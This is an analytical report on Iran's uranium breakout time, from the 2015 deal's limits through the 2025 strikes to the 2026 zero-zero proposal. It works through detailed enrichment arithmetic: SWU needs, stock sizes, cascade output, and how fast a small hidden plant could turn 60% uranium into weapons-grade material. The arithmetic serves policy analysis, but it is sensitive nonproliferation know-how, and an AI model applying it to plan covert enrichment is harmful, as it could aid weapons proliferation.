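### From the limits to twelve months

For ten years the deal let Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060 of its 18,472 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Natanz, according to the Belfer Center's chapter *Uranium*. About 1,000 more stayed at Fordow but could not process uranium. The rest went into storage under IAEA monitoring, along with the IR-2ms. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, or the equivalent in other forms, and its enrichment could not exceed 3.67%.

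Moniz said that the centrifuges, the stock and the enrichment level had to come "together" to produce a breakout time of one year. The table uses the separative work formula to show why, assuming one significant quantity, 0.4% tails and 1 SWU a year per IR-1 centrifuge. "Large stock" means enough 3.5% enriched uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment.

| | Large stock | 300 kg of 3.67% gas |
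|---|---|---|
| 18,472 IR-1s | 1.2 months | 2.6 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 4.3 months | 9.3 months |

Limiting only the stock would have roughly doubled breakout time, and limiting only the centrifuges would have almost quadrupled it. Together, the limits made it nearly eight times as long.

The stock limit also had to be low to have any effect. Einhorn noted that 1,000 to 1,200 kg of gas enriched to 3.5% is enough for a first bomb, so a limit of 3,000 kg would not have delayed that bomb. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, which is enough to make about 7 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a little over a quarter of what Iran would need. The rest would have to come from natural uranium.

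The formula gives 9.3 months because it describes an ideal plant. At 0.9 SWU per machine, the low end of Washington's range, it gives 10.4 months. According to *Uranium*, the official estimate of about a year used the output inspectors had observed from the IR-1s and allowed for Iran's cascades being arranged to make reactor fuel.

ISIS and specialists at the University of Virginia had estimated how much a real plant's results would differ from the ideal. Einhorn lists four of their cases. The last column gives the ideal result for the same equipment, using the previous table's assumptions.

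| IR-1s | Stock of uranium gas | ISIS estimate | Ideal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100 kg at nearly 20%, 1,000 kg at 3.5% | About 6 months | 3.4 months |
| 6,000 | 1,500 kg at 3.5% | About 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2,000 | 1,500 kg at 3.5% | 12 to 14 months | 10.9 months |
| 6,000 | 500 kg at 3.5%, the rest natural | 12 months | 7.0 months |

The gap is widest in the last case, where the formula's estimate is five months too short. This is also the case most like the final deal, since Iran would have to begin partly with natural uranium. The plant would have to turn that into low-enriched uranium before enriching it further, which probably adds losses and delays. If a similar gap applied to 5,060 machines and 300 kg of gas, breakout would take more than a year. The US claim of "at least" a year therefore looks reasonable for the machines Iran was allowed to run.

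### The calculation month by month

*Coming Up Short* has a simpler model of the same deal, which readers can check by hand. Iran begins with 5,000 SWU a year of working centrifuges and 300 kg of 3.67% uranium. Each month the plant makes more 3.67% uranium from natural uranium, which takes 4.7 SWU per kilogram. Iran also reinstalls two cascades a month, each with 170 IR-1s, and they start to count the month after. The amount produced in month n is therefore

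(5,000 + 340 × (n − 1)) / (12 × 4.7) kg

which is 89 kg in the first month and 125 kg in the seventh. By the end of the seventh month the plant has made 747 kg, and with the original 300 kg Iran has more than the 1,000 kg it needs. The whole plant then switches to enriching that uranium to 90%. This takes another 1,000 SWU, or a little over a month and a half, so the total is about nine months. The author adds some time to rearrange the cascades, with what the post admits is "some hand-waving", and gets "closer to a year".

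The post gives the tails of the first step as 0.003% uranium-235, which must be a slip for 0.3%. With 0.3% tails the formula gives 4.7 SWU per kilogram, as in the post, but with 0.003% it would give about 21. This slip doesn't affect the result. The model also mistakenly counts Iran's 300 kg of gas as 300 kg of uranium. With the correct 203 kg, Iran has only 950 kg after seven months and has to continue for an eighth month.

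The model also stops at 25 kg of 90% uranium, a tenth less than a significant quantity. For the full 27.8 kg, Iran would need about 1,130 kg of 3.67% uranium and about 1,100 SWU to enrich it to 90%. The table makes these changes one after another and leaves out the time for rearranging the cascades.

| Assumptions | Enough 3.67% uranium by the end of | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Month 7 | 8.6 months |
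| Stock corrected to 203 kg | Month 8 | 9.6 months |
| Stock corrected, full significant quantity | Month 9 | 10.6 months |
| The same, with 500 machines reinstalled a month | Month 8 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with none reinstalled | Month 11 | 13.7 months |

With both corrections the model gives between ten and eleven months, so a few weeks of rearranging are enough to reach a year.

The last two rows show how much breakout time depends on how fast Iran reinstalls centrifuges. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* reports that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 the year after. The model's rate of 340 a month, or about 4,000 a year, is slower than Iran's rate in either year. At Iran's fastest yearly rate, 500 a month, breakout takes about a month less.

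The model's last step is also wasteful, since it leaves 1.5% uranium-235 in the tails. In 2013 high tails would have made breakout faster, because Iran had plenty of enriched feed. Under the deal it had very little, so it would have had to spend months enriching uranium and then discard part of it in the tails. With 0.4% tails in the last step, the corrected estimate falls from 10.6 months to 9.0. The post suggests that a less wasteful route, with a stop at 20%, would take longer. That may be true of real cascades, which technicians would have to rearrange more than once, but the formula alone gives a shorter time.

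### The stored machines

The biggest dispute over the twelve-month estimate was about the roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges that Iran had to put into storage. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), the official figure assumed they would stay in storage. The institute thought Iran would probably put them back into use in a breakout, and that this would cut the time to seven months.

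An IR-2m in a cascade does about 3.7 SWU a year, so adding 1,000 of them to the 5,060 IR-1s would raise total output by nearly three quarters. If all of them ran from the first day, breakout would take about seven months instead of twelve. If Iran reinstalled them at two cascades a month, reinstallation would take three months and breakout would take just under eight months in total.

Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, criticized the official estimate, calling it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave about 14,000 spare centrifuges unused. A Brookings author who had worked on the US fact sheet for the interim agreement accepted that Iran would use them but defended the estimate, replying that technicians need a long time to install, balance and spin up thousands of machines, and that centrifuges tend to break "in epic fashion" when people rush. Inspectors would also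 notice the work almost at once.

This is a good answer for 13,000 IR-1s, because even at its fastest Iran had needed two years to install 11,000. It is a weaker answer for the IR-2ms, because there were only about six cascades of them, each machine had nearly four times the capacity of an IR-1, and Iran had already installed them once. If Iran hurried, seven or eight months looks like the better estimate. Other governments would probably know from the first week, when Iran broke the seals on the storeroom, but they would have four or five months less to respond.

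Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its old centrifuges. Brookings objected that Iran would then demand a factory to replace IR-1s that broke down, and that a lawful factory would make a secret one harder to spot. This objection doesn't apply to the IR-2ms, because Iran didn't need them as spare parts for IR-1s. Iran had a different reason to keep them, since it intended to take them out of storage in year 11 and start enriching with them.

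### After year ten

The limits on centrifuges were due to loosen after ten years. Iran had given the IAEA a plan for the years that followed, and the governments in the deal had seen it but not published it. The Associated Press obtained the plan in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security then published its text. Under the plan, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines by the end of year 13, and add one cascade each of the more powerful IR-6 and IR-8.

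ISIS estimated annual output at 12,500 SWU for the main group, 975 for the IR-6s and 1,092 for the IR-8s, or 14,567 SWU in total. That is about three times the output during the first ten years. With the stock still limited to 300 kg, ISIS divided the twelve-month breakout time by three and got four months. A year earlier, after talking to US and European officials, it had estimated six months.

The plan might have allowed breakout time to fall below four months. If the new machines turned out to do 5 SWU a year or more, Iran could install 2,500 of them, however far they exceeded 5. At 6 SWU each, the main group alone would produce 15,000 SWU a year. But the IR-4 had not worked well and the IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium, so Iran might have fallen behind its own plan.

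The plan contradicts one argument made for the deal. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says the limits on advanced machines in years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity the same. But the text that ISIS printed says Iran "will expand installed enrichment capacity" over those years.

| Source | Year of the deal | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| ISIS, 2015 | 13 | 6 months |
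| ISIS, 2016 | 13 | 4 months |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | 13 | About 10 weeks |
| Obama | 13 to 15 | "Almost down to zero" |
| *Uranium*, some contributors | 15 | 2 to 3 months |
| *Uranium*, others | 15 | A few weeks |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | 16 | Under 3 weeks |

The ten-week estimate comes from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, which predates the leak of the plan. The deal let Iran build 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year from year nine, and the Center counted each year's output as equal to 4,400 IR-1s. Five years of output plus the original 5,060 IR-1s equals about 27,000 IR-1s, which gives a breakout time of ten weeks. But under the plan, only about 230 of these advanced machines would be operating by year 13. Ten weeks is therefore a worst case, in which Iran has installed everything it was allowed to build and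 all of it works.

Obama's "almost down to zero" was too pessimistic for year 13 on any of these estimates, but it was roughly right about what could happen after year 15, when the limits on the stock, the enrichment level and the number of machines would all end. ISIS believed that Iran wanted to expand quickly to 100,000 SWU a year. Scaling from twelve months in the same way gives a breakout time of about 18 days for a plant of that size, and less with a larger stock.

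The Center suggested four weeks as the danger point, because the deal's procedure for settling disputes could by itself take 30 days.

### Whether a year was enough

The most detailed case against the one-year figure came from former CIA director Michael Hayden, former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, and Ray Takeyh, who had worked at the State Department. Their Washington Post article, reprinted by Derasat as *The Iran Time Bomb*, describes, office by office, how officials would have to deal with a violation.

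Several US agencies and laboratories would first examine the evidence, and it could be months before the director of national intelligence was confident enough to go to the president. The IAEA would then ask Iran for access, and Iran would dispute the evidence, offer a partial visit and hold back key people, which could take months more. Next the United States would have to persuade the Security Council, including Russia and China, which would take "at least a few more months" by the article's estimate. Only then could new international sanctions begin, and they would take time to have an effect.

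The article doesn't give exact figures, but if each of the three stages takes three months, nine months pass before the first new sanction. Robert Menendez, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Kerry in 2014 that every earlier set of sanctions had needed at least six months' lead time before anyone could enforce it, and longer to enforce in practice. That brings the total to at least fifteen months. With a one-year breakout time, Iran would by then have had a bomb's worth of uranium for at least three months.

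Kerry answered that sanctions would not decide the matter. He said a government that openly broke the agreement and raced for a bomb would have made "a huge, consequential decision", and the United States would "respond immediately". The physicist Rob Goldston, quoted by the Wisconsin Project, also called it "illusory" to think new sanctions could change Iran's mind within a year, and described military action as "the best bad option". The Wisconsin Project concluded that any deal with a one-year breakout time must depend on the threat of force, and that some of the deal's supporters hadn't noticed this.

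That conclusion seems right. A year is long enough for an air strike, which is what Samore had in mind from the beginning, but too short for a full round of diplomacy and sanctions followed by a strike. Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh doubted the threat because the United States had never used force over a broken arms-control agreement.

Defenders of the deal also doubted that Iran would ever race to build a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association, a government was very unlikely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for one untested bomb, and Brookings added that a country with a single bomb is an obvious target for attack. Several bombs would take much longer. By the ideal formula, 5,060 IR-1s would need another eleven months to enrich enough uranium for a second bomb, because the first would have used up the enriched stock. Einhorn thought uncertainty would also deter Iran, which might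 guess how long diplomacy would take but could never be sure that other countries would wait for it to end before bombing.

The critics' other argument is harder to answer. They expected Iran to cheat in steps too small to cause a crisis, such as enriching slightly above the limit, running an unreported workshop, or doing some weapon research. Most of the delays they describe arise from this kind of cheating, where the evidence is doubtful and governments can argue over what it means. An open dash at Natanz would leave much less to argue about. But small violations at declared plants can shorten a later dash, and hidden ones may never involve those plants, so even a two-year breakout time would not have solved the problem.

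## Iran after 2018: how a year shrank to days, and what the figure left out

Donald Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still put breakout time at about twelve months, the length the negotiators had intended. By March 2022 a State Department official was putting it at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said it was "probably less than one week".

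Some analysts outside government gave shorter estimates. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022) put breakout time at zero. The Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* estimates that by late 2024 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for five or six bombs in under two weeks.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Breakout time | What had changed |
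|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Dan Coats | About 12 months | Nothing yet |
| June 2020 | Estimates cited by the Arms Control Association | 3 to 6 months | Larger stock |
| March 2022 | State Department official | As little as one week | Enrichment to 20% and 60%, advanced centrifuges |
| September 2022 | Albright and colleagues | Zero | Enough 60% uranium to use as it was |
| Late 2024 | Arms Control Association | Under two weeks for 5 to 6 bombs | More 60% uranium and more advanced centrifuges |
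| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than one week | The same |

### A larger stock, then richer uranium

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits step by step in May 2019, telling the IAEA in advance. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5%, more than five times what the deal allowed. It was also running about 1,000 more IR-1 centrifuges than the permitted 5,060, and several hundred advanced centrifuges.

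Most of the fall in breakout time to three to six months came from the larger stock of enriched uranium. By the separative work formula, a stock large enough for a whole bomb cuts the time for 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges from 9.3 months to 4.3, and the extra thousand IR-1s cut it to 3.6. Raising enrichment from 3.67% to 4.5% mattered less. It would have saved about an eighth of the work if the whole stock had been at 4.5%, but not all of it was.

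The range was so wide partly because nobody had a long record of the advanced centrifuges' output. Analysts knew the older IR-1's output from a decade of inspection reports, and the New York Times reported in 2015 that the United States had its own cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions. In January 2020, when the stock had passed 550 kg, a former US nuclear official declined to give a figure in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*: "I don't know, and neither does anyone else who is speculating publicly right now."

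The next fall in breakout time came mainly from the higher enrichment level. Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% at Fordow in January 2021 and to 60% at the Natanz pilot plant in April. By early March 2022 it had 33.2 kg at 60% and 182.1 kg at nearly 20%, according to the stock tables of Albright and colleagues. The 60% uranium was not quite enough for a bomb, so Iran would have had to add some from the other stock. With 0.4% tails, producing a bomb's worth from the two stocks would have taken about 200 SWU, a ninth of the 1,815 SWU needed from 3.5% uranium. Iran's total enrichment output had also roughly doubled since mid-2020, to about 12,600 SWU a year, which halved the time needed for the remaining work.

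At 12,600 SWU a year, 200 SWU takes six days. The State Department's figure of one week was therefore close to the shortest time possible with every centrifuge running, although Iran could have freed a few days for set-up by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails.

The advanced centrifuges had a longer-lasting effect than the 60% uranium. Iran could dilute the uranium or ship it abroad, but its technicians would still know how to run the newer machines. State Department officials said that even if Iran returned to all the deal's limits, its breakout time would be less than a year. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official, had similarly argued in CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* that without experience with advanced centrifuges, Iran would probably have used less efficient ones in a breakout.

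### One bomb from the 60% stock

By 17 May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kg of 60% uranium, almost half as much again as in February, Fortune (2025) reported. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that the stock had reached 440.9 kg by 13 June. (The Congressional Research Service gives this as the weight of the gas, but the IAEA counts only the uranium in it. Reading it as gas would turn ten bombs' worth into seven.)

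With 0.4% tails, one significant quantity takes 41.8 kg of 60% uranium and 122 SWU, so 440.9 kg is enough for ten bombs. The number of days depends on how many centrifuges Iran uses. Iran Watch assumes 174 machines to a cascade, with 4 SWU a year for each IR-2m or IR-4 and 6.6 for each IR-6. The average is nearly 800 SWU a year per cascade in the proportions Iran had installed. Eight such cascades produce 17.5 SWU a day, enough for one significant quantity in seven days. Iran had 125 cascades of all types in June 2025, so it needed only a small part of the plant to meet the estimate of "probably less than one week". Albright and colleagues put the IR-6 at 3.6 SWU a year, which would add about a day to the eight-cascade time.

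With that much feed, Iran could also have wasted some to save time. If it left the tails enriched to 20%, one bomb would take 48.6 kg of feed instead of 41.8 but only 62 SWU instead of 122. Iran would have had enough for nine bombs rather than ten, but could have made each in about half the time. However, the IAEA describes the stock as enriched "up to" 60%. If the average was 54%, as Iran Watch assumes, the original 41.8 kg and 122 SWU per bomb would rise to 46 kg and 150 SWU.

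None of these figures includes set-up. In 2013 Albright had allowed two weeks or more for it, which would be longer than the whole enrichment here. Iran had since done some of that work in advance. At Fordow it had modified one IR-6 cascade so that operators could change enrichment levels quickly, and at the pilot plant it had tested equipment for feeding in 20% uranium and withdrawing more highly enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues call this practising breakout "under a civilian cover". They still allowed weeks for the last step, from 60% to 90%, partly because they assumed Iran would use only two cascades for it.

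Their breakout time of zero counts 60% uranium as bomb material, because it can fuel a crude bomb without further enrichment. They consider about 40 kg more than enough. By mid-May 2022, Iran's 60% stock had reached 43.1 kg, which was also a full significant quantity by the IAEA's definition. The officials' estimate of one week is the time needed to reach 90%, the level in Iran's known weapon designs. A bomb made from 60% uranium would be larger, heavier and harder to fit on a missile. Both figures are defensible, because the analysts mostly disagreed about what counts as bomb material rather than about Iran's centrifuges.

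From September 2022 to June 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew eightfold, from 55.6 kg, and its enrichment output roughly tripled. The official estimate of breakout time went from as little as a week to less than a week. That estimate covers only the time to produce material for a first bomb, so it barely reflected that Iran now had enough for ten.

### More than three years at a week

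From early 2022 until June 2025, Iran could have produced a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in about a week, but it made no known attempt to do so. US intelligence agencies said publicly in 2025 that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in March 2026 that his agency had never had information about a "structured systematic" effort to build a nuclear weapon.

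There were some signs in the other direction. In 2024 US intelligence stopped repeating that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable nuclear device. Albright and colleagues also suspected that Iran had briefly reached 90% enrichment in late 2021, when it fed uranium enriched to nearly 20% into small groups of advanced centrifuges and then mixed the product back into the tails. But nobody has published evidence that Iran collected any weapons-grade uranium.

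In 2020, when breakout time had already fallen by half or more, Kelsey Davenport wrote for the Arms Control Association that Iran was taking and announcing reversible steps to press the other parties for sanctions relief, and that its political calculations did not seem to have shifted towards a bomb. She argued that focusing on breakout makes a bomb look inevitable and encourages governments to seek a technical answer to a political decision. The next five years fit her view well, and for more than three of them, anyone who treated breakout time as a countdown would have wrongly expected a bomb every week.

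Still, a few years without a race for a bomb are weak evidence about what Iran would have done later. A government with a one in ten chance of racing for a bomb each year would get through three years without trying about 73% of the time. Iran's leaders may also have held back because they expected inspectors to catch them and airstrikes to follow. If so, their restraint was partly due to detection and the threat of force, and would not have lasted without them.

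The important comparison is still between breakout time and the time needed to detect a breakout and respond. Detection at the declared plants was fast. IAEA inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. But if they had found a breakout on its second day, other governments would have had about five days to confirm it, agree on a response and carry it out. That is too short for diplomacy and barely long enough for an air strike already prepared.

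So from 2022 other governments depended on Iran not trying to produce a bomb's worth of uranium. A government unwilling to depend on that had to act before any violation occurred. The Polish research institute PISM (2026) says Israel decided to strike because it saw Iran's capabilities as a growing existential threat. Davenport had warned that an attack would only delay the programme and might push Iran towards a bomb. A year's breakout time would have given a nervous government less reason to strike first, which seems a better argument for the 2015 target than any claim about what Iran intended.

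### A week for the uranium, a year for the bomb

The figure of a week also left out the time needed to build the weapon. In April 2022 a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that this would take Iran about a year, allowing for gaps in its knowledge. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but didn't explain his assumptions. Albright and colleagues allowed up to six months for a crude device and a year or two for one mounted on a missile. Israel's 2020 estimate of two years was the longest.

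On the 2015 estimates, the uranium and the weapon work would each have taken about a year, and Iran could have done both at the same time. On the US government's figures for 2022, the uranium would have taken a week, but the weapon work would still have taken about a year. Breakout time had therefore fallen by 98%, while the time to a bomb had hardly changed. Iran had got much closer to a bomb only on Milley's estimate.

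This supports Davenport's complaint that breakout estimates make the danger look more immediate than it is. The fall in breakout time was still dangerous, even if Iran could not have built a bomb any sooner, because Iran could choose the order of the work. Under the deal, it would have had to run centrifuges illegally for a year in halls that inspectors monitored. By 2022, it could have done the weapon work first, on a laboratory scale that Iran Watch says would be difficult to detect, and left the enrichment for the final week. If other governments missed the laboratories, their first warning would have come a few days before Iran had everything it needed.

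Davenport also objected that a state would want several bombs and would need longer to make them. That objection was strong under the deal but got weaker as Iran's uranium stock grew. In September 2022 Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could have enough uranium for three bombs within a month and for five within four months. By June 2025 the 60% enriched stock alone was enough for ten.

A remaining objection to breakout time is that it leaves out secret sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* describes them as Iran's likelier route, since the IAEA would almost certainly detect a breakout at the declared plants. The reply in Defense One was that using only secret sites would take much longer. That was true in January 2020, when Iran had a few hundred kilograms of low-enriched uranium and would have needed a large hidden plant.

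A stock of 60% uranium makes a small hidden plant sufficient. Iran Watch considers one with 1,044 advanced centrifuges, in a space the size of two and a half basketball courts. Starting from natural uranium, it would need more than four years to make enough for five weapons. From 60% uranium it would need 45 days. (Iran Watch assumes 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per weapon, less than a significant quantity, and doesn't count the time to build the plant.)

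Nobody outside Iran knows whether it has spare centrifuges for a secret plant, because it stopped letting the IAEA monitor its centrifuge workshops in February 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10% more advanced machines than it installed over the next four years, it would have had about 1,334 in reserve. By the formula, that many could turn 42 kg of 60% uranium into a bomb's worth in about a week, as fast as the official estimate for the declared plants. These spare machines are hypothetical, and neither the US government nor the IAEA has described evidence of a secret enrichment plant. To supply such a plant, Iran would still have had to remove the 60% uranium from storage that inspectors checked, so by then regularly counting that uranium was the best protection.

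Defenders of breakout time claim less for it than politicians did. Their stronger argument is that it helped negotiators compare one set of limits with another. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service much the same in 2021, calling breakout "a useful analytic framework" for the talks on enrichment. The weaker argument is that fissile material is the slowest part of making a weapon, or "the long pole in the tent", as Defense One calls it. By 2022 this was no longer true of Iran.

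The same State Department official said the figure was "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically" and became "an important political yardstick". The figure was good for choosing between 4,000 and 6,000 centrifuges, but it became the public measure of how close Iran was to a bomb, and it was never much good for that. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that breakout "does not accurately measure" Iran's capability. By October it had changed this to "did not completely measure", which is fairer.

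### June 2025 and the end of counting

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in, and the attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, extensively damaged the underground halls there, and probably caused very significant damage at Fordow. The three plants had held more than 20,000 centrifuges. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

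Estimates of what was left differed widely. According to PISM, Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could rebuild them in three to four months. Iran Watch estimated that Iran would need from less than a month to several years to make enough uranium for a small arsenal.

The table shows why nobody could do much better. It gives the time to make one significant quantity, assuming 0.4% tails and Iran Watch's figures for centrifuge output. It excludes the time to build or repair a plant.

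| Advanced centrifuges still working | With the 60% stock | With only the 5% stock | With only natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 | 3 days | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| 1,044 | 10 days | 16 weeks | 12 months |
| None | Never | Never | Never |

In 2013 analysts argued about the details, and their estimates of breakout time usually differed by a few weeks or months. After June 2025 they no longer knew which row or column of this table applied. The formula still works, but it requires the size of the uranium stockpile and the number of centrifuges, and outsiders didn't know either.

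The IAEA had lost track of the centrifuges first. After Iran ended the monitoring of its centrifuge workshops in 2021, inspectors could still count the machines in the declared halls, but not those Iran made and kept elsewhere. In June 2022 Iran had the agency's remaining surveillance equipment removed, including 27 cameras. The agency says it won't be able to restore its "continuity of knowledge", or unbroken record, of centrifuge production. It kept measuring the uranium, so estimates for the declared plants remained reasonably sound until the strikes.

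Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

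The figure of 440.9 kg still appears in accounts of Iran's programme, but it describes a single day and was partly an estimate. The IAEA started with its last full count, from 17 May, and added what it had checked since and what the plants usually produced. On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister told the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, so some of the uranium may have been moved before it could be bombed. In March 2026 the minister said the enriched uranium was under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to dig it out. Institute for Science and International Security (2026) notes that the IAEA identifies the Isfahan tunnels as a place where Iran stored 20% and 60% uranium, and that activity there in February 2026 worried the agency.

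By November 2025 the IAEA had resumed inspections at some of the 13 facilities unaffected by the attacks but had visited none of the seven that were hit, Al-Monitor (2025) reported. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). That month the agency said it could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to PBS. A new war then brought more strikes on nuclear sites.

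In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor that month but got no access elsewhere, and that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. The agency aims to detect missing highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months.

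The strikes almost certainly lengthened breakout time at the known plants, but detection latency, previously a matter of days, now had no upper limit. US and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Other governments still have spies and satellites, but neither can measure how much uranium is in a tunnel. If Iran has moved 42 kg of the 60% stock to a small hidden plant, breakout could take ten days and might be over before anyone had evidence it had begun.

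Inspectors could not settle this quickly even if Iran let them back in. They would have to find the uranium, measure it and compare it with records that stop in June 2025, and Iran could plausibly blame the bombing for anything missing. If the new count were a tenth below the old one, 44 kg would be missing, enough for a bomb.

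## The 2026 proposal for zero enrichment and zero stock

In February 2026, US negotiators proposed that Iran keep essentially no centrifuges or enriched uranium, which would leave inspectors far less to count. According to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, they wanted Iran to dismantle its sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, hand over its enriched uranium and accept terms that never expired. Iranian officials were preparing to offer instead to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years and dilute the uranium enriched to 60% in phases. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

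A ceasefire in April ended the heaviest fighting, and on 17 June both presidents signed the Islamabad memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed to decide what to do with the enriched uranium, with dilution on site as the minimum. JINSA's *Reversal of Fortunes* (2026), a hostile analysis from a Washington think tank, suggests that the best thing about the memorandum may be its 60-day freeze on all enrichment-related work.

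Technical talks followed in Switzerland on 21 and 28 June. According to Defense One (2026), Vice-President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors back in, but Iranian officials denied agreeing to this. The memorandum soon collapsed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

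Reports in November described a Qatari and Pakistani plan to cap Iran's enrichment at 3.67%. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it was not discussing any nuclear details, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Profile's *Переговоры США и Ирана зашли в тупик из-за споров об уране* (2026), citing the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, reported that Washington still wanted a detailed plan for eliminating the uranium and a written guarantee that enrichment would not resume, while Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. On 4 December, Ravid's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two governments had no direct talks planned and that Trump would not decide what to do next before the new year.

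"Zero-zero", meaning no enrichment and no enriched uranium, is still only a proposal. Its breakout time is worth working out anyway, because no deal can set a lower limit on either.

### From nothing to a bomb's worth in half a year

The calculation is in *Coming Up Short* by Matthew Sharp, a physicist who directed Iran nuclear issues on President Biden's National Security Council staff, according to MIT Security Studies Program's *Dr. Matthew Sharp joins the Center for Nuclear Security Policy* (2026). It supports *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article he wrote with Nate Swanson, whom WNYC's *How the War in Iran Might End* introduced as a former US negotiator with Iran. Sharp and Swanson argue that after 2018 Iran learned to build better centrifuges and install them faster, and that bombing can't remove that knowledge.

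Sharp uses the same month-by-month model as for the 2015 deal but changes two inputs. Iran installs six cascades a month, the rate IAEA reports showed in 2025, instead of two. Each machine does 6 SWU a year instead of 1. Each month of installation therefore adds 6 cascades × 170 machines × 6 SWU = 6,120 SWU of annual capacity, 18 times as much as before.

The table gives the kilograms of 3.67% uranium that Iran would have at the end of each month in two cases. Iran starts with the working centrifuges and the stock that the 2015 deal allowed in the first case, and with neither in the second.

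| End of month | 2015 limits restored | Zero-zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 389 kg | 0 kg |
| 2 | 586 kg | 109 kg |
| 3 | 891 kg | 326 kg |
| 4 | 1,306 kg | 651 kg |
| 5 | | 1,085 kg |

Iran needs 1,000 kg before it can start the last step, enrichment to 90%. With the 2015 limits restored, it would have that amount early in the fourth month, compared with seven months using the old machines. The last step requires another 1,000 SWU, which by then would take about two weeks. Sharp adds time to set up the cascades for this step and estimates a total of four to five months.

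Under zero-zero, Iran would reach 1,000 kg late in the fifth month, and the total breakout time would be "maybe 6-7 months". Even the strictest possible limits on enrichment would therefore give other governments about half the warning that the 2015 deal was designed to give.

### Why the speed of installation matters so much

Sharp notes that counting new machines only from the following month makes his fast cases a little too slow. Counting them at once gives a formula simple enough to show what drives the result. Suppose Iran starts with no centrifuges and adds r SWU of annual capacity each month. After t months it has a capacity of r·t, its average capacity has been half that, and it has done r·t²/24 SWU of work. If a bomb's worth takes W, then

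t = √(24W / r)

By Sharp's route, a full significant quantity takes about 6,400 SWU. With r at 6,120, t is 5.0 months, before any time for set-up.

The next table separates the two changes since 2015, faster installation and better machines. It uses the corrected sizes of the stock and the significant quantity given earlier, and leaves out set-up.

| Iran installs each month | 2015 limits restored | Zero-zero |
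|---|---|---|
| 2 cascades at 1 SWU a machine | 9.8 months | 21.3 months |
| 6 cascades at 1 SWU | 7.4 months | 12.3 months |
| 2 cascades at 6 SWU | 5.9 months | 8.7 months |
| 6 cascades at 6 SWU | 3.9 months | 5.0 months |

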